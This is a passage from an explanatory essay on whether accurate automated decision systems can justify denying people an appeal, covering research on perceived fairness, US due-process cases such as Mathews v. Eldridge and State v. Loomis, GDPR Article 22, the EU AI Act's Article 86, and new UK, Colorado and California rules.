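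Nobody in the study had to choose between accuracy and appeals, though a defender of accuracy without appeals might still cite these figures. Participants also tended to see an inaccurate result as unfair in itself. One wrote that results that were incorrect in any way were "unfair all around". Someone who believes that has as much reason to want a wrong decision about her corrected as to want accurate software. Another participant complained that an unfair prison assessment would be hard to appeal if nobody could explain it.

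### Acceptance as an aim of regulation

Abiri thinks regulators should make public recognition of AI's authority a separate goal, alongside safety and performance, partly because people cooperate more willingly with power they regard as rightful. A system that works well can still fail if the public resists it. He uses social media as an example. Platforms let many more people publish, but the public still came to ask why a few companies should make the rules for speech, and more accurate moderation would not settle that question.

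His proposals go beyond appeals. He wants institutions that the public already recognises, such as legislatures and regulators, to adopt the important rules, and he wants those rules and the reasons for them in language that ordinary people can follow. People also need "a credible second look" at decisions about them, which he says must be "more than theatrical". For that, he sets three conditions:

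1. The company that made the decision cannot choose which cases the reviewers hear.
2. Reviewers have a guaranteed right to see the record.
3. Their rulings lead visibly to remedies and to changes in policy.

He would also publish short deadlines and not let silence count as a refusal. Robodebt, which continued after hundreds of defeats at the tribunal, clearly failed the third condition. Patients waiting for an answer under WISeR would have had something to enforce if there had been a deadline with consequences.

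These are good conditions for an appeal, but it is less clear that the public's recognition depends on them. Abiri cites survey research from China in which Fu, Xu and Zhang found that the outward forms of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see policies as more legitimate, even online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri warns that acceptance based on form alone is fragile, particularly in democracies, and that people lose faith once they see a procedure as theatre, though this happens only if they notice the pretence.

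### Appeals that only look real

Some evidence suggests that giving people a say can make them more satisfied even when it has no effect on the outcome. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target. They let some students comment before the target was set, let others comment only after it was final, and gave the rest no say. Students who commented too late to change the target still rated the procedure as fairer than students with no say did, although those who commented in time rated it fairest. Similarly, Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that settings meant to control what users see made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked.

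People who have depended on an appeal can be much less satisfied with the process. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* reports interviews with people who had lost their Instagram or TikTok accounts. Transgender users and sex workers in particular had trouble getting their accounts back, and they described the appeals as opaque, unfair and unjust. Someone who got an account back the next day would have less reason to give an interview, so the interviews are not evidence about the average appeal. But they show why a survey of the general public can miss the problem. If software wrongly refuses 2 percent of claimants, a random sample of 1,000 claimants will include about 20 who were wrongly refused, and the other 980 may be content with an appeals process they have never used.

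Even a successful appeal may leave people dissatisfied. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook, which then required real names, suspended Lance Brown Eyes's account because its software treated some Native American surnames as fake. He got his name back, but he was angry that others had not, and Facebook changed the system only after users went to the press. The researchers held nine workshops with 33 artists and members of racial and sexual minorities, groups whose posts platforms have often wrongly removed. Participants wanted better communication and more compassion. They also wanted people like themselves to help make the decisions.

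Greater acceptance can make mistakes harder to find. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people, and 200 appeal. If its refusal letters were warmer and clearer, only 100 would appeal, because the other 100 would assume that such a considerate agency must be right. More people would say in a survey that they accepted the agency's decisions, but another 100 would lose money they were owed.

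Acceptance also does not give an institution the right to decide, which is why Stone and Mittelstadt object to treating public approval as proof of legitimacy. Rejection does not prove that a system is illegitimate either, because people may reject a lawful and accurate one if they dislike computers or wanted a different answer. Acceptance does not make a decision correct. Bismillah Bee's husband did not own a car, and that would have been true even if every family in Telangana had accepted its refusal.

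## How does the law weigh accuracy against the right to be heard?

When an American court decides whether a family should have had a hearing, it considers how often the agency makes wrong decisions, but not whether the public accepts them. A good accuracy figure can therefore weaken the family's claim to a hearing. European privacy law, by contrast, lets people contest some automated decisions however accurate the software is.

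### Goldberg and Mathews

The US Constitution bars states from taking a person's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare. New York City let people object in writing before it stopped their payments, but gave them a hearing only afterwards. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible family might have nothing to live on while it waited. The city also had to give its reasons, let recipients speak and question witnesses, and leave the decision to an impartial official.

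Bellovin's *Contestability* highlights two parts of the ruling that bear on software. The Court thought written objections were inadequate because many recipients had little education and could not pay for help. It also held that the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. *Contestability* also describes a later case, Barry v. Lyon (2016), in which Michigan had refused food assistance to Walter Barry and others because a database wrongly listed them as wanted for felonies. They sued and won because the state had denied them due process.

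The Supreme Court was less demanding in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards.

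Eldridge lost. The majority thought that disabled workers were usually less desperate than welfare recipients, and that doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

The ruling still let Eldridge challenge the decision to stop his payments. He could see his file and reply in writing before the payments stopped, and he could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. The low estimated risk of error therefore affected only the timing of his hearing.

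### One automated benefit cut

Suppose a state's software stops food benefits for 100,000 households a year and is wrong about 2,000 of them, or 2 percent. Each household receives $300 a month and would wait ten months for a hearing after the cut, so a wrongly cut family goes without $3,000. A hearing before the cut costs the state $500, including the benefits it pays to ineligible families in the meantime. Assume that hearings catch every mistake.

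The first factor strongly favours the families, because they need the money for food. The second and third favour the state, because hearings for everyone would cost $50 million and prevent 2,000 mistakes, or $25,000 for each family saved from losing $3,000. The state could argue that a hearing afterwards is enough.

Suppose that 95,000 of the cuts relied on households' own income reports, and 950 of those were wrong. The other 5,000 relied on a vehicle register that the software had matched by name, and 1,050 of those were wrong. The overall error rate is still 2 percent, but it is 1 percent in the first group and 21 percent in the second. Hearings for the second group would cost $2.5 million, or about $2,400 for each mistake prevented, which is less than the family would lose. The same test then supports a hearing before the cut for anyone whose case depends on a name match.

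In Mathews, the Court said that due process depends on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The result can therefore depend on which cases a court groups together. An agency will usually prefer the largest group, where a faulty name match hardly changes the average error rate. A claimant can ask for a narrower group only if she knows that her case came from the faulty match, and the agency may be the only one that knows this.

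An agency may also quote a system's overall accuracy, but the second factor concerns the risk of a wrongful deprivation, so the relevant figure is the share of cuts that are wrong. The fraud software in the earlier example was 98 percent accurate overall, but if the agency had stopped benefits for everyone the software flagged, two-thirds of the cuts would have been wrong.

The justices had to consider reversal rates for disability decisions that ranged from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent, depending on which cases were counted. The higher figure covered only decisions that people had appealed. The Court treated the statistics as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. New evidence also makes Medicare Advantage reversal rates hard to interpret.

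The Mathews test can also help officials choose between software and staff. According to *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, a summary of Coglianese and Lai's article, they consider the test as one of three methods for making that choice. They prefer a checklist that also covers effects on the people concerned and the wider public.

### What the test leaves out

If the software never made a mistake, a hearing would have no value under the second factor, and the state could save money by abolishing it. In 1976, Jerry Mashaw, who wanted quality control alongside hearings, criticised the test for considering the accuracy and cost of decisions but neglecting other values, including people's dignity. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe similarly argued that "to be a person, rather than a thing, is at least to be consulted".

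The objection is correct that the test leaves something out, but it does not settle what kind of hearing people should have. Huq's doubts apply here, because an interview with a hostile official may be more humiliating than a letter. Someone who values participation can reply that agencies should conduct better hearings.

The Supreme Court values hearings for more than their accuracy. In Carey v. Piphus (1978), Chicago schools had suspended two pupils without proper hearings. The Court held that even if the suspensions were justified, the pupils were entitled to nominal damages of up to one dollar, because the right to a hearing does not depend on whether it would have changed the result. The ruling means that an agency cannot excuse a missing hearing by proving afterwards that its decision was right.

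### Two secret scores

Eric Loomis tested this body of law when he challenged his COMPAS score. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected to a drive-by shooting, including fleeing from a traffic officer, and received a six-year prison sentence. Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret.

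In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use a risk score in sentencing, with limits. It reasoned that the defendant could check the score's inputs, which came from public records and his own questionnaire answers. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders rather than individuals, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it is biased against minorities.

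These limits are weaker than they look. The warnings give judges reasons to doubt the score, but no way to work out how much to discount it. The score can also influence a judge's sentence without her realising it, even if she gives independent reasons for it. A defendant who confirms that all the inputs are correct still does not know whether the program weighed them sensibly.

A federal court in Texas was more sympathetic to a similar complaint the following year. Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS, which owned the program, kept the equations and code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might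 change everyone else's score.

The judge in the Houston case treated the accuracy of teachers' scores separately from the teachers' ability to check them. He rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use, because a public employer may use an imperfect measure if it is rational. But he let their claim about fair procedure go to trial, because without more information they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The parties settled in 2017 without a final ruling that the district had broken the law, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not independently check.

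The two rulings may differ partly because Loomis's sentencing judge had other evidence, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job mainly because of her score. But the courts also disagreed about what a person needs to verify. In Loomis, verifying the inputs was enough, while the Houston judge thought the teachers might also need to verify the calculation. His view fits better with Stewart's litigation data, in which people without evidence almost never won, and with the advice in *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) that a government system must be able to reproduce a disputed decision from the same inputs. He did not insist that SAS's trade secrets be published, because a district can also comply by no longer using the scores to decide whether teachers keep their jobs.

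Landau and colleagues list several ways a government system can be wrong. Some errors come from bad training data or false personal records, while others arise because the software misstates the law or an official misreads its output. The list also includes errors that a probabilistic tool makes even when everyone does everything perfectly. Landau and colleagues want individuals to be able to contest all of these errors, which goes further than Huq's proposed right. They add that if some AI techniques are incompatible with such challenges, governments should not use them where people have a right to contest.

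### Where due process stops

The Constitution's due process rules bind governments but generally not private companies. In Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison (1974), a privately owned electricity company had cut off Catherine Jackson's supply without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that she had no due process claim, even though the state regulated the company and had given it at least a partial monopoly. A due process claim against a lender or private employer that automates its refusals would be even weaker.

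The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets Americans dispute errors in their credit files, and credit bureaus must usually investigate within 30 days. Lenders must also tell applicants the main reasons for refusing a loan. These duties apply however accurate the lender's model is, but they don't give applicants a general right to have a refusal reconsidered.

Even against the government, a person has a right to be heard only if the Constitution protects the interest at stake. Someone who already receives a benefit usually has a protected interest in it. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a first-time applicant does too, though several lower courts have held that one does when the law promises the benefit to everyone who qualifies. An unsuccessful applicant for a government job usually has no protected interest.

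### The right to contest in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

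Under the GDPR, the duty to keep personal data accurate is separate from the right to contest an automated decision. People can have false data corrected, as Nadia could in the earlier example, where her file contained another woman's default. Even if her file were accurate, she could still contest the refusal, and the lender could not reject her challenge just because its model is right 98 percent of the time.

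Article 22 is less specific when a law authorises the automation, as it may for a welfare agency. It requires "suitable measures" to protect people but does not say these must include a right to contest the decision. National administrative law often provides that right, but when the Dutch parents who lost childcare benefit went to court, the courts ruled against them for years.

The EU's Court of Justice has made Article 22 harder to avoid. In the SCHUFA case, a German credit agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled in December 2023 that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had not decided anything, while the bank could say it did not know how the score worked.

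In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of which personal data the credit company had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see. This makes it harder for a company to rely on secrecy than it was in Loomis.

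The Court suggested that the company might explain how different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation would help the customer qualify next time, but Freiesleben and colleagues found that it may not reveal whether the refusal was wrong.

Article 22 also leaves most of the procedure open. In 2021 the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban compared it with older systems for contesting decisions. A law can specify the steps of a challenge and the grounds for winning, or leave either to the organisation. American law on credit card billing specifies both. It lists the errors a customer can dispute and gives her 60 days to write to the card company, which must reply within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The company cannot try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

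Online copyright disputes in the United States also follow detailed steps, but some of the grounds, such as fair use, are vague. Under Europe's "right to be forgotten", search engines judge vague requests largely by their own procedures. The GDPR includes a right to contest and normally gives the organisation a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complicated. But it does not say what a person must prove or whether the decision stands in the meantime. Kaminski and Urban see merit in a right to contest decisions by private companies as well as governments, but think it needs careful design, and their comparison supports this. Under the GDPR, a lender could tell Nadia within the month that an employee had reviewed her file and agreed with the software, and she might struggle to show that this was not enough.

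### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change the start of Article 22 from a right not to face automated decisions to a description of when they are lawful. A company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision, but people would keep the right to contest it.

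AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the Commission is abandoning a general ban. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early text from the Council, which represents the member states, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council of the EU's later draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to face such decisions, but appears to accept that a company may automate a contract decision that a human could make.

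The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position. Until the EU adopts a final text, the existing Article 22 and the two court rulings still apply.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because it also applies when a human makes the decision using a high-risk system's output. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

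Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation but no right to have the decision changed, so it cannot replace an appeal. The right to an explanation applies however accurate the system is. Another part of the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but meeting that requirement does not excuse an organisation from explaining a decision.

It is unclear when this right starts. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk uses to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, so a rejected applicant could argue that she already has the right. But the rule that makes a system high-risk was also postponed, so a company could answer that Article 86 does not yet cover any system. Until a court or the EU settles this, applicants can't be sure of having the right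 before December 2027.

A related duty to tell people when an organisation uses a high-risk system on them is less ambiguous. Digital Policy Alert reports that the agreement behind the amendment set fixed dates for this duty to start. Until then, some people who might want an explanation will not know that software was involved.

### Britain's new rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced it. The new rules, in force since February 2026, let organisations automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

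In return, the organisation must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and get a human to intervene. These safeguards now cover significant automated decisions generally. Britain has therefore made automation easier without making the right to contest depend on accuracy. The rules apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

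### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions from January 1, 2027, in areas such as lending, housing, work and public benefits. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, an organisation must tell the person what part software played and how to exercise their rights. The person can have false data corrected and can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's answer.

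This describes a review better than the GDPR does, but the organisation has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A company could argue that reviews of a very accurate system would cost too much for the few mistakes they found. Accuracy would then help decide whether a review was worth its cost, as it does under Mathews. The act also does not require anyone to correct a prediction or a score. Nadia could remove the other woman's default from her file, but if her only complaint was that equally good models gave her different results, she would depend on the human review.

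The act has wide exemptions. It excludes fraud prevention, so it may not cover decisions like those that caused so much harm in Michigan. It also exempts most decisions by health-care organisations, and treats many insurers as compliant if they are subject to another state law. Only the attorney general can enforce the rights it creates. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for 2026–27, assuming the work would take less than half of one extra employee's time. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises the act for its exemptions and for not letting people sue.

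The rules were still in draft in late October, when the attorney general's office held a hearing on them. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. The office has kept the January date but says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

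California's rules also start on January 1, 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only when software replaces human decision-making. For significant decisions, a business must generally let people opt out of automation or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

One exception comes very close to letting accuracy replace an appeal. An employer or college does not have to offer either option if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would perform, and the software does this without unlawful discrimination. This resembles Huq's "well-calibrated machine decision". If a generally reliable tool misjudges an applicant, she can still ask how it used her information, but the rules give her no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. Maria, the 58-year-old engineer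 in Stewart's example, would be in a better position if she could show that the tool penalised her age, because the exception would then no longer protect the employer.

### What applies in December 2026

| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | Can accuracy excuse the lack of a challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| US due process | In force, for governments | Partly: a low risk of error can justify a later or simpler hearing |
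| GDPR Article 22 | In force, with changes pending | No |
| AI Act Article 86 | Start date unclear, December 2, 2027 at the latest | No, but it provides only an explanation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In force since February 2026 | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 | Not expressly, though a company may say that review costs too much |
| California's automated decision rules | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 | Yes, for some hiring and admission tools |

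Under the GDPR and the British and Californian rules on automated decisions, an organisation can avoid the duty to let people contest a decision more easily by involving a human than by proving that its software is accurate. The rules usually do not apply if an employee actually weighs the evidence and makes the decision. A lender might therefore hire someone to look at every score, although experiments show that people often follow software when it is wrong. California requires the human to understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the power to change the decision. Australia's aged care assessors would fail that test because they do not have the power to change the decision.
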